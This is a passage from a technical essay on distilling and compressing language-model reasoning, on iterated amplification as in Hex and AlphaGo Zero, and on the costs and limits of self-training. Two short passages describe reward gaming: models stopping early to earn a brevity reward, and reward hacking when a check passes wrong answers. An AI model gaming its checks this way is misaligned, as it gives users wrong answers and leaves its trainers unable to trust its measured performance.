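The student trained on Llama's versions wrote an eighth as many tokens and lost about three points. Chopping traces greatly reduced accuracy in mathematics, where the end of a trace usually contains steps that the answer needs, but did no harm in science. Full traces gave the highest overall accuracy for every student and both teachers, but not in every subject. A Llama 8B student did better at mathematics with rewritten traces (70.2% against 67.1%), because the version trained on full traces hit the token limit on 6% of all questions.

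Rewriting the traces also takes compute, though only once. The full traces came to 635 million tokens, so having Llama 70B read them and write short versions takes roughly 10²⁰ FLOP. Training a 9B student on the shorter text saves about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the student's shorter answers make up the rest after about 2.6 million answers. If Ministral 14B does the rewriting instead, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is less than the 3 × 10¹⁹ saved in training.

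A developer can even do without the second model. Reasoning models write a shorter trace for each question when a prompt contains several unrelated ones. *ConPress* collects these shorter traces, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the model on them so that it also writes shorter traces for single questions.

### Learning to answer from half a trace

Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, leave the traces as they are and train the model to need less of them. A frozen copy of the model acts as teacher and writes a full trace and an answer. The training program cuts the trace at a random point, anywhere from the first token to the last, and the student learns to give the teacher's answer from what remains:

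loss = KL(teacher's answer given the full trace ‖ student's answer given the cut trace)

The loss covers only the tokens of the answer, so nothing in it rewards brevity. The trained models nevertheless stopped reasoning sooner when left to themselves. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with a limit of 8,192 tokens and token counts for correct answers only:

| Test | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
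|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 783 | 247 | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| Countdown (reach a target from given numbers) | 1,209 | 660 | 84.9% | 81.3% |
| MATH-500 | 2,810 | 1,570 | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Dolci (harder mathematics) | 6,915 | 3,328 | 34.2% | 24.2% |

The model kept almost all of its accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 but lost nearly a third of its accuracy on Dolci. The teacher got about two thirds of the Dolci test questions wrong, so on similar training questions the student was probably learning to guess wrong answers early. A version trained only on GSM8K questions did better on Dolci than the original model, scoring 39.3% with 5,624 tokens, but fell to 86.2% on MATH-500. All these scores are slightly inflated because the team used results on the test questions to choose which stage of training to report.

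### Copying a concise teacher's habits

Fine-tuning on saved text can damage a model that already reasons well. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports four attempts to fine-tune Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on text from Phi-4 or Qwen models. Average accuracy in mathematics fell by 33 to 51 percentage points. Both 4B students scored below the 53.0% that the original Qwen3-4B achieves with its reasoning mode off. On-policy distillation changes a model less, since the student trains on its own text.

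The concise teacher can be the same model with a different prompt. In a method called CRISP, Sang, Xu and colleagues instruct the teacher to solve each problem concisely, give the student no such instruction, and train the student with reverse KL on its own answers. They replace the teacher with a fresh copy of the student every 50 steps. A model page, Hugging Face's *CRISP*, lists the results for Qwen3-8B:

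| Setting | MATH-500 | Tokens saved | AIME 2025 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.7% | | 70.4% | |
| Instruction only, no training | 95.6% | 39% | 62.1% | 14% |
| After training | 95.7% | 57% | 58.8% | 28% |
| After training, with a warning not to rush hard problems | 95.7% | 32% | 65.8% | 18% |

Adding a sentence to the prompt was enough to achieve more than half of the token saving on MATH-500. On the AIME, the strongest version solved the equivalent of three or four fewer problems out of 30. The method also raised the MATH-500 score of DeepSeek's Llama 8B student from 71.3% to 82.1%, but DeepSeek had measured 89.1% for that model, so the gain may be due more to a low starting score than to better reasoning.

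The largest reduction in tokens without a loss in performance comes from a teacher that had learned brevity through RL. In *OPD Support in Miles*, LMSYS, a group that builds open-source software for AI models, used RL to train one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, to solve competition problems in shorter responses. It then used that copy as the on-policy teacher for the original model. The original had averaged 18,675 tokens and scored 0.846 on held-out problems. After distillation, it mostly used between 5,500 and 6,700 tokens, about a third as many, and scored 0.895, slightly above its teacher. Most of the drop in length came right after the first update, which suggests that the model could already reason briefly and only had to do so more often.

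When RL rewards short answers, a model can earn the reward by stopping before it has solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) avoids this by penalising length only on problems the model has already mastered. Training starts by rewarding accuracy alone, then adds the length penalty, and switches back to accuracy before performance collapses.

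Training a model to reason in fewer tokens doesn't require a larger teacher. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a model on the difference between the probabilities it assigns when prompted for light thinking and for heavy thinking. But self-distillation is unreliable. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using as the teacher the same model with extra information about the problem. Reasoning improved only under narrow conditions. Otherwise, answers grew longer for no benefit, accuracy declined, or the model's behaviour collapsed. *OPSD Compresses What RLVR Teaches* suggests this is because, in long traces, such a teacher is better at identifying redundant text than at supplying better steps. If so, the method suits models that already reach the right answers but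 use too many tokens to do so.

### A lookup, a calculation and a proof

Suppose one person asks a model for the capital of Japan, another asks for the sum of 50 numbers, and a third asks for a proof of a new theorem in which each step depends on the one before.

A model can recall the capital of Japan from its parameters, so a reasoning trace adds nothing. Many science test questions probably also require only recall, which would explain why student models trained on answers alone do well on them.

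The other two requests need work at run time, and a language model can do only a limited amount of it in one pass. The model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. A model that answers immediately can therefore do only a few dozen steps that depend on one another. If it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input for the next token, and the model can use the whole stack again to build on it. Wider layers let a model do more computation in parallel, but they don't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence.

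A long sum needs less of a chain than it seems to. The model could add the 50 numbers in pairs, then add the totals in pairs, and finish in six rounds. Reasoning models mostly don't work like this. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave DeepSeek's R1 students sums, bracket-matching problems, parity problems (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) and lookups in a list, each with up to 500 items. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with the number of items:

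chance of success ≈ floor + (start − floor) × exp(−n/ν)

Here n is the number of items and ν sets how slowly accuracy declines. For sums, ν rose from about 26 in the 1.5B student to about 364 in the 70B student, so larger models could handle much longer sums, but not in fewer tokens. Length grew with the number of items in all four tasks, including the lookup, at about the same rate for every model size. This may be because all of these students learned from the same DeepSeek traces, and a large model trained to be brief might well use fewer tokens.

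The proof is the hardest to shorten. A model can recall a famous proof because it has read it many times, but for a new theorem, it can't begin the later steps until the earlier ones exist. Training can still teach the model to judge which step to try next, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to pick strong Go moves when playing without search. A model that judges this well would skip the dead ends, which may make up most of a long trace, and write only the steps that lead to the result.

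Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, tested how far a model can merge steps that depend on one another. Their problems are chains of additions, subtractions and multiplications, with every result taken modulo 23. They fine-tuned models on chains of up to 24 operations and tested them on chains of 32 to 104. Some training traces showed every operation, and others merged two or four operations into one written step. Models of every size needed more training on the coarser traces to reach the same accuracy, as did a 7B model trained on real competition mathematics.

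A model has far more to learn before it can jump straight to the result of several steps. If each step adds, subtracts or multiplies by one of 23 numbers, there are 69 possible steps, 4,761 ordered pairs of steps and about 23 million sequences of four. Many sequences have the same effect, so the model doesn't have to memorise them all. When data was limited to 6,000 examples, repeating them 64 times helped if the traces listed the merged operations. It hurt if the traces omitted them, apparently because the models memorised the examples.

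Models trained to merge steps also struggle to take them one at a time. After training on pairs of operations, 3B models solved long chains with an even number of operations but failed on those with an odd number, which leave one operation unpaired. RL on short odd chains fixed this by teaching the models to split the pairs, although the reward checked only the final answer. Running more RL on a model after shortening its reasoning may therefore make the reasoning somewhat longer again.

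### Whether the gains come only from thinking longer

The philosopher Toby Ord, in his writing on how RL scales, argues that much of the gain from reasoning training comes from getting models to think for longer, and comparatively little from better thinking at a given length. If he is right, RL mostly teaches a model to use more inference compute, which the user would pay for on every question. That would limit all of these methods, because the gain would disappear when the developer cut the thinking.

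Shortening a model's reasoning can reduce its accuracy. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Qwen3-4B scores 77.1% across the mathematics tests with its reasoning mode on and 53.0% with it off, using the same parameters. On the AIME, the scores are 60% and 20%. Tight token limits also reduced accuracy on easier problems. In *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026), accuracy on problems from the John O'Bryan Mathematics Competition fell from 69% with no limit to 62% at 400 tokens and 42% at 100. The steepest fall was in the section of multi-step numerical problems.

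Limits are a harsh test for a model that hasn't been trained for short reasoning, though, because they cut it off partway through a long answer. Training the model to reason briefly first makes the test fairer. Silvestri and Cetin measured Qwen3-4B under many limits, before and after their training. The table shows results at a limit of roughly a third of the usual length for each test.

| Test | Token limit | Accuracy at 8,192 tokens, before training | At the limit, before training | At the limit, after training | Share of the loss recovered |
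|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | 94.5% | 54.7% | 86.3% | 79% |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | 91.4% | 67.0% | 76.0% | 37% |
| Dolci | 2,048 | 34.2% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 16% |
| Countdown | 512 | 84.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 12% |

Training recovered most of the loss in school arithmetic but little of it in harder mathematics or on Countdown, where the model has to try one combination of numbers after another. On those last two tests, the model used most of its tokens for reasoning that this method could not replace.

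Other methods have done better. The LMSYS student cut its reasoning by two thirds on competition problems and became more accurate, so at least that much of the original text was unnecessary. In Griot and colleagues' experiment, the 9B student trained on Llama's rewritten traces kept 94% of the mathematics gain that full traces give over bare answers, with an eighth of the tokens. Both results are evidence against the strong form of the objection, that the gain is proportional to length. But they don't show that a model can do without long reasoning altogether, because the LMSYS student still writes about 6,000 tokens per problem and the tests in the other experiment were mostly school-level.

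A model may also need to reason at length to discover a method that it can later carry out in fewer tokens. In that case, the developer pays for some of the long reasoning only once, during training. The LMSYS result is consistent with this, since the concise teacher started from a model that wrote 18,000 tokens. However, LMSYS did not test whether a model that had never reasoned at length could have learned the same short solutions.

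The objection is strongest for problems near the limit of a model's ability. CRISP lost nearly 12 points on the AIME while using 28% fewer tokens. When questions vary in difficulty, a developer can shorten the reasoning only for the easy ones. *NaturalThoughts* trained a student on full traces for difficult questions and bare answers for easy ones. That student scored 38.9%, slightly more than one trained on full traces for every question. A provider whose users mostly ask easy questions could save most of its tokens this way, but one that sells help with research mathematics would save much less.

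## Repeated cycles of search and retraining

The methods so far mostly make an existing capability cheaper to use, but the same tools can also make a model more capable. A developer first amplifies the model, which means using more inference compute to get better outputs, for example by searching through many options or letting the model reason at length. The developer then trains the model on those outputs so that it can produce similar ones with less compute, and repeats the process with the improved model. This is called iterated amplification and distillation, and its best results so far come from board games.

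### Expert Iteration in the game of Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, trained a program to play it with a method they called Expert Iteration. The "apprentice" is a neural network that picks a move in a single pass. The "expert" is a tree search that runs 10,000 simulations before each move. Each round has four steps:

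1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and records which moves it prefers.
3. The apprentice trains on those preferences.
4. The search uses the new apprentice to decide which moves to examine first, which makes a stronger expert for the next round.

Progress depends on how much better the search plays than the network guiding it, and on how much of that advantage the next network learns. If either is close to zero, repeating the cycle brings little improvement.

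In Hex, the first network trained on 400,000 moves from a plain search and then won 87 of 162 games against that search, so a single pass through the network played about as well as 10,000 simulations. Adding the network to the search halved the search's speed, but the combination still beat the plain search in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%. In later rounds, networks playing without any search comfortably beat the searches from earlier rounds. The final program won 59.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, even when MoHex had ten times as many simulations.

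### How AlphaGo Zero trained on its own search

DeepMind independently developed nearly the same method and used it on Go, with about 100,000 times as much training compute by Anthony and colleagues' estimate. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program, which Google DeepMind (2017) called its own teacher, started from random play and was given the rules but no human games.

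AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and gives two outputs, a probability p for each possible move and a value v, which predicts the winner on a scale from −1 to +1. The search then runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each one follows a path of moves, at every step choosing the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely visited. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path.

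The number of visits to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually much better than the network's own. Suppose that the network gives move A 60% and move B 10%, but the search finds that B leads to better positions and spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations there. The training target for B is then 75%. The program plays the game to the end, records the winner as z (+1 or −1), and trains the network on both targets at once:

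loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + a small penalty on large parameters

The first term trains the network to predict who wins, and the second trains it to predict what the search will choose. The second is ordinary distillation, with the network plus search as the teacher and the network alone as the student.

AlphaGo Zero's best network so far played 25,000 games per round. After every 1,000 training steps, DeepMind tested the updated network in 400 games and adopted it if it won more than 55% of them. The first full run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

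By a rough estimate, searching for better moves used several hundred times as much compute as training the network on them. If a game lasts about 200 moves, search in the three-day run needed about 4.9 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 evaluations per move ≈ 1.6 × 10¹² network evaluations. Training used 1.4 billion positions, each requiring about as much compute as three evaluations.

### How much of the search the network absorbed

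DeepMind then trained a network with twice as many blocks of layers for 40 days. It compared several versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

| Player, with 5 seconds per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

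The network alone was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched for five seconds on 176 GPUs, so it had learned to do without search roughly what a large search could do two years earlier. But AlphaGo Zero with search was 2,130 points stronger than its own network. At that gap, the network would be expected to win fewer than one game in 100,000.

The zero on the Elo scale is arbitrary, so the ratio of 3,055 to 5,185 doesn't mean that the network absorbed 59% of the search. The gap between the ratings also overstates what the network failed to learn, because the network trained on searches of about 0.4 seconds, while the rated program had 5 seconds, enough for about 20,000 simulations at the same speed.

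Even so, much of the benefit of search did not transfer. According to Forethought, training stopped helping when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the results of the search. The network was surprisingly late to learn ladders, capturing sequences that can run right across the board and that human beginners learn early. Reading a ladder requires following a long chain of dependent moves, which is probably difficult for a network with a fixed number of layers.

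The cycles made each simulation more useful, so the same amount of search produced far better play. The program still had to search on every move to play at full strength.

### Christiano's version without a score

The rules of Go determine the winner. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, wanted a procedure like AlphaGo Zero's for tasks without such rules, such as giving good advice on economic policy. His October 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* proposed replacing the tree search with any process that calls a model many times to reach a better judgement, such as breaking a question into parts or thinking for longer. The model then learns to give that judgement directly.

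Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested a version of this cycle in which a person splits each question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answer. At first the model's answers are useless, so it learns to answer only questions the person can answer alone. Once it can do that, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones.

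The experiments used five artificial tasks and a hand-written program in place of the person. In one task, the model is given a rule for moving between 64 numbered positions and must find the position reached after up to 64 moves. A question about 64 moves can be split into two questions about 32. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice as much compute per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while the model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples.

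Christiano and colleagues say that this is no evidence about whether people can split up real tasks in the same way. The method is also less stable in principle than AlphaGo Zero's, as Christiano accepted in the comments on his 2017 post. Even a game of Go between two bad players has a winner, and that result corrects the network's judgement. Nothing in Christiano's method detects when a person combines bad answers into a worse one.

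### Self-training in language models

For language models, the simplest form of the cycle is to apply rejection sampling to a model's own answers and fine-tune it on the ones that pass. *STaR* (2022) used this well before the first reasoning models. The model writes its reasoning for each problem in a set with known answers. If its answer is wrong, it is shown the correct one and writes reasoning that leads there. It then trains on the correct solutions, both those it found unaided and those it wrote after seeing the answer, and the process repeats. As *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out, the developer needs only questions and final answers, because the model supplies the reasoning.

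STaR also had two lasting problems. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not improve even at arithmetic because it produced too few correct solutions to learn from. On yes-or-no questions, models often reached the right answer by luck, so bad reasoning got into the training data.

Developers now train reasoning models with RL that follows a faster version of the same cycle, updating the model after every batch of attempts. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a full-scale run on a model with 1.02 trillion parameters, 42 billion of which are used for each token. Each step uses 16 attempts at each of 1,568 problems, or about 3 billion tokens in total. The run cost $2.6 million and raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, from 58.4 to 72.6. Generating attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, training for 43.5%, and grading for 12.7%. Search is a much smaller share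 of the cost than in AlphaGo Zero, mainly because the model trains on most of the text it generates, whereas AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations to get one training example.

Part of the grading cost comes from comparing attempts that all pass the tests. These comparisons reward better and shorter solutions, so the same training makes the model more capable and cheaper to run. Xiaomi also released a 9-billion-parameter student and found that RL improved it further.

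A slower form of the cycle uses one model's outputs to train the next. DeepSeek did this within the R1 project when it retrained its base model on an intermediate model's checked answers. Anthropic says the training data for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 included synthetic data from other models, but does not say which models or how much. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside review of Anthropic's disclosures, found that the company's summaries describe training data mostly at a high level. The practice is well documented, but its contribution to the strongest commercial models is not public.

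Developers can also reuse the solutions that specialists found during training. *Motif 3* (2026) takes the usual approach of training specialists, six with RL and one by fine-tuning, and distilling them into one model. *REGEN* (2026) instead collects the attempts that specialists made during their own training and trains the general model on those, without running the specialists again. It reports similar performance to distilling from the finished specialists, with much less compute. This makes sense if finding good solutions takes most of the compute, since the specialists have already found them.

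### The cost of a rare correct answer

Suppose that a model solves a certain problem once in 100 tries and a program can check the answer. On average, the developer has to generate 100 answers to get one correct reasoning trace. With R1's average answer of 8,793 tokens, this takes

100 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ = 6.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP,

or about a dollar at the earlier estimate of one cent per answer. Training on the trace once takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the search costs 33 times as much as the learning. The number of tries also varies a lot. A batch of exactly 100 has only a 63% chance of containing a correct answer, and a 95% chance requires about 300.

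If p is the chance of success on one try, the average cost of a trace is the cost of one answer divided by p:

| Chance of success | Answers per correct trace | FLOP | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2 cents |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ | $1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 6.5 × 10¹⁸ | $100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | $10,000 |

The cost can be worth it if the model then solves similar problems more often. Suppose a model solves one kind of problem in 1 of every 100 tries, at a cent per try, so each successful trace costs about a dollar. If training on 1,000 of these traces raises its success rate to 1 in 2, each later problem takes about 2 tries instead of 100, which saves about 98 cents. The $1,000 search then pays for itself after about 1,000 more problems.

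The number of tries needed to solve a problem grows exponentially with the number of difficult steps. If a solution has four such steps and the model gets each right one time in ten, it solves the whole problem once in 10,000 tries. If training on easier problems raises the chance for each step to one in three, it succeeds once in 81 tries. The best reason to expect one round to help the next is that a modest improvement on each step brings much harder problems within reach. Checking each step separately would help even more, because a model with a one-in-ten chance at each step would need about ten tries per step, or 40 in total, rather than 10,000.

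Developers seldom search this hard during RL. Xiaomi samples a group of 16 attempts at each problem and discards the group if all of them pass or all fail, since the model learns nothing from it. If the model solves a problem once in 100 tries on average, only 15% of groups contain a success, and at one in 10,000, only 0.16% do. Most of the training signal therefore comes from problems that the model can already solve fairly often.

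### When the check is unreliable

A check that sometimes accepts wrong answers does the most damage on the hardest problems, because those problems produce many more wrong answers. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are correct, assuming the check never rejects a correct one.

| Chance of success | Check accepts 0.1% of wrong answers | Accepts 1% | Accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 92% | 53% |
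| 1 in 100 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

When a model solves a problem in 1 of 100 attempts, a check that accepts 1% of wrong answers would leave about half the training data wrong. Sampling more answers does not lower that share, because it produces correct and incorrect answers in the same proportion.

Filtering out wrong answers barely improved the students in the OpenThoughts experiments, but those students were learning from a stronger model, and even its wrong answers contained useful reasoning. Selection matters more when a model trains on its own outputs, because it is the main way to make the training data better than what the model already writes.

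When no program can check answers, developers often check whether repeated answers agree. *AgenticQwen* (2026) keeps a generated reasoning problem only if a strong model answers it consistently over several attempts. This filter removes unclear questions, but it also removes questions the strong model only occasionally gets right, and it accepts any mistake the model makes every time. It is a reasonable way to bring a small model closer to a large one, though poorly suited to improving the strongest model.

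If the check passes a certain kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind of answer more common, a problem called reward hacking. The share of wrong answers that pass then rises each round. Xiaomi built several layers of defence against this.

### Whether the gains compound

In the Forethought essay on inference scaling, Toby Ord argues that the gains from distillation could compound. A developer could start with a model such as GPT-4o, amplify it into a reasoning model, and train a new model to give the reasoning model's answers without the long reasoning. The new model would be more capable than GPT-4o at the same running cost, and the developer could amplify it again. Each cycle might take much less time than a new pre-training run. Ord describes this as a possible form of recursive self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero used such a process to go far beyond human ability in Go.

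How far the process goes depends on whether each round's gain is larger or smaller than the last. If every gain is a fraction r of the one before, the total approaches

first gain / (1 − r)

The model's total gain is limited to twice its first-round gain if r = 0.5, and to ten times that gain if r = 0.9. It has no limit only if r stays at 1 or above. Ord thinks it unclear whether the process would work for language models, and he lists ways it could fail, including an early plateau, steps that take too long, and a need for ever larger models.

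Go had advantages that most language tasks lack. The result of a game could be checked perfectly, and the opponent improved along with the player, which kept the training problems at about the right difficulty. For a language model, someone has to keep supplying harder problems. AgenticQwen automates part of this by using each round's tasks to construct harder ones for the next, but a strong model still has to solve them first.

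Loss of variety is another likely limit. Training on successful answers makes the model's most common approach even more common and can crowd out a rare approach that would have worked on harder problems. In the Qwen team's comparison, for example, RL did not increase the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries. AlphaGo Zero addressed this by adding random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a model generated new examples aimed at its weaknesses, and the selection method was designed to prevent the decline that can occur when models train repeatedly on their own text. The gains still shrank over nine generations, which suggests that r was below 1 even with careful selection.

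A more basic objection is that a model can't learn anything from its own outputs that it did not already contain. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) offers some support for this. It took models from before their RL training and, without changing their parameters, trained a short prompt of 256 vectors for them, using the RL-trained version as the teacher. One 35-billion-parameter model scored 64.0 before RL and 70.4 after it, while the pre-RL model with the prompt scored 72.3. If such a small addition can reproduce the gain, RL probably made existing abilities easier to use more than it created new ones. In this experiment, though, training the prompt still required a model that had gone through RL.

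The objection is too strong as a general rule. AlphaGo Zero's first network played at random, and it learned only from the rules and the results of games. A compiler or a proof checker can add information in the same way. Some evidence suggests that models can improve even without an outside check. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes training a model to write new documents based on existing ones, such as a coding tutorial based on a research paper, and then pre-training on the results. The model improved without a stronger teacher or new outside data, which the work attributes to more efficient use of the original text. The original text presumably limits how far this improvement can go.

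Finally, a model of fixed size may stop improving. The gain from search data also depends on the network's design. When DeepMind trained four kinds of network on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games, a better design raised the program's rating by more than 600 points, and combining its two networks into one added about another 600. If later cycles need larger models as well as better designs, the cost of each token will rise as ability does, cancelling part of the saving from distillation. This matters for forecasts that treat training and running costs separately, which a later section covers.

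### Giving the teacher the solution

Searching for correct answers takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried on-policy distillation with a copy of the student as the teacher. Only the teacher sees a worked solution to the problem, which removes the need to generate 100 attempts.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that this made reasoning models worse. They trained five models on about 15,000 problems and tested them on three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025), with 16 attempts per problem.

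| Model | Average accuracy before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

The likely reason is that a teacher that can see the solution doesn't need to search for it. When the student writes "wait" or "but" and reconsiders, the teacher often gives those tokens a low score, even in answers that turn out to be correct. In one such answer, a single "but" had a log-probability score of −12.7. After training, the models reconsidered and checked their work less often. They did as well as before, or better, when limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but lost accuracy at limits of 32,000 and above, where long reasoning helps most. Kaur and colleagues say they have not proved that this is the cause.

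Their comparisons do show that the decline came from giving the teacher the solution, not from on-policy distillation itself. When an 8-billion-parameter teacher was given only the question, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the same teacher was also given the solution, the student's score fell to 35.0%. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution, and turning off the student's reasoning mode during training prevented almost all of the decline for Qwen3-4B.

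Some models also benefited from the shortcut. On Countdown, the number puzzle from the previous section, two models without long reasoning gained about half a percentage point each, and OLMo-7B-Think improved from 67.9% to 69.5%. The shortcut may suit tasks where the student has little need to explore. For difficult mathematics, a developer would probably do better to train on traces from a model that had to find the solution itself, since those traces include the false starts and corrections that the student will need. However, producing each of those traces takes 100 attempts.

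## What smaller students fail to learn

The affordability argument depends on a cheaper model being able to learn what an expensive one has learned. People who doubt this often say that small students are worse than their teachers, but that can mean several things. A student may know fewer facts, fail more of the hardest problems, do badly on tasks unlike those it was trained on, or imitate its teacher's style without the reasoning. These weaknesses don't always occur together, and some matter more than others. Knowing fewer facts may hardly matter if the student can search the web, but a student that only sounds like its teacher is of little use.

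### Style without substance

The worry about style dates from 2023, when developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, with results that looked surprisingly good. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that human raters liked these models because their answers were fluent, confident and well structured, like ChatGPT's, but the facts in them were much less reliable. Imitating ChatGPT across a broad range of subjects did not improve scores on a standard test of general knowledge, and sometimes lowered them.

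Students could learn more than style from reasoning traces, and researchers began to test them on problems with checkable answers, where a fluent but wrong answer gets no credit. DeepSeek's 7B student solved more than half of the 2024 AIME problems.

Much of the visible change in students trained on long reasoning traces is stylistic. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that the probabilities of words such as "wait", "But" and "Let" shifted most after this training, though "wait" often introduces a useful recheck.

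Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, give a better reason to think that students learn more than a style. They fine-tuned a 1.5B model on its own correct answers to mathematics problems, and its test score rose by only 0.8 points. When they instead used correct answers from an RL-trained version of the same model, the score rose by 11.6 points. The RL-trained model's answers were no longer than the original's and contained fewer words like "wait", so the student must have learned something less visible from them.

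Liu, Yan and colleagues (*Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, 2025) tested whether students still reason like their teachers on new problems. They had three distilled models, including DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students, answer questions from the AIME and GPQA Diamond. For every sentence in the answers, they compared the probabilities that the distilled model, its teacher and the original student (the model before distillation) gave it. If a sentence was much more likely under the teacher than under the original student, they attributed it to the teacher. If the teacher and original student gave it similar probabilities but the distilled model gave it a clearly different one, usually a higher one, they counted it as an existing habit that distillation had strengthened.

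On average, these two types made up more than 70% of the sentences. The teacher's influence was greatest near the start of an answer, where the model analyses the question and plans. But in DeepSeek's two students, habits that distillation had strengthened were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. So students carry some of their teachers' reasoning over to new problems, but distillation can also reinforce bad habits. The method can't show whether a given sentence helped to solve the problem.

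### Facts and the number of parameters

Size matters most clearly for facts, because a model can work out a sum but must have memorized the year a museum opened. A model can store an estimated 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a student with 7 billion parameters could hold 1.75 gigabytes of facts, and R1 could hold about 168 gigabytes.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether this limit still holds for newer models. Its 1,400 questions are increasingly obscure, and the hardest are about the research of little-cited computer scientists. Among 93 open models of known size, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. On reasoning tests, the size needed for a given score has halved roughly every three and a half months. If the same were true of facts, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 points a year. They rose by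 less than 2, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. At 16 points per tenfold increase in size, a 7B student would score more than 30 points below a teacher of R1's size, however good its training.

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted Li's scores better than active parameters did, and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A student could therefore store many facts while doing little computation per token. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has this design, with 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. However, *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash scored 34.1% at maximum reasoning effort on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, while the larger V4-Pro scored 57.9%. Pro scored at least 45% at every effort setting, so longer reasoning did not make up for Flash's smaller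 size.

Smaller models store fewer facts, and neither thinking nor RL can recover a fact that a model never stored. Thinking does help a model recall facts it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as GPT-5 have stored 95% to 98% of the facts it tested. These models fail to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answer directly, but only 11% to 12% when they think first. RL has a similar effect. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), models needed fewer tries to produce a correct fact after RL, but their advantage over the same models before RL shrank as the number of tries approached 256.

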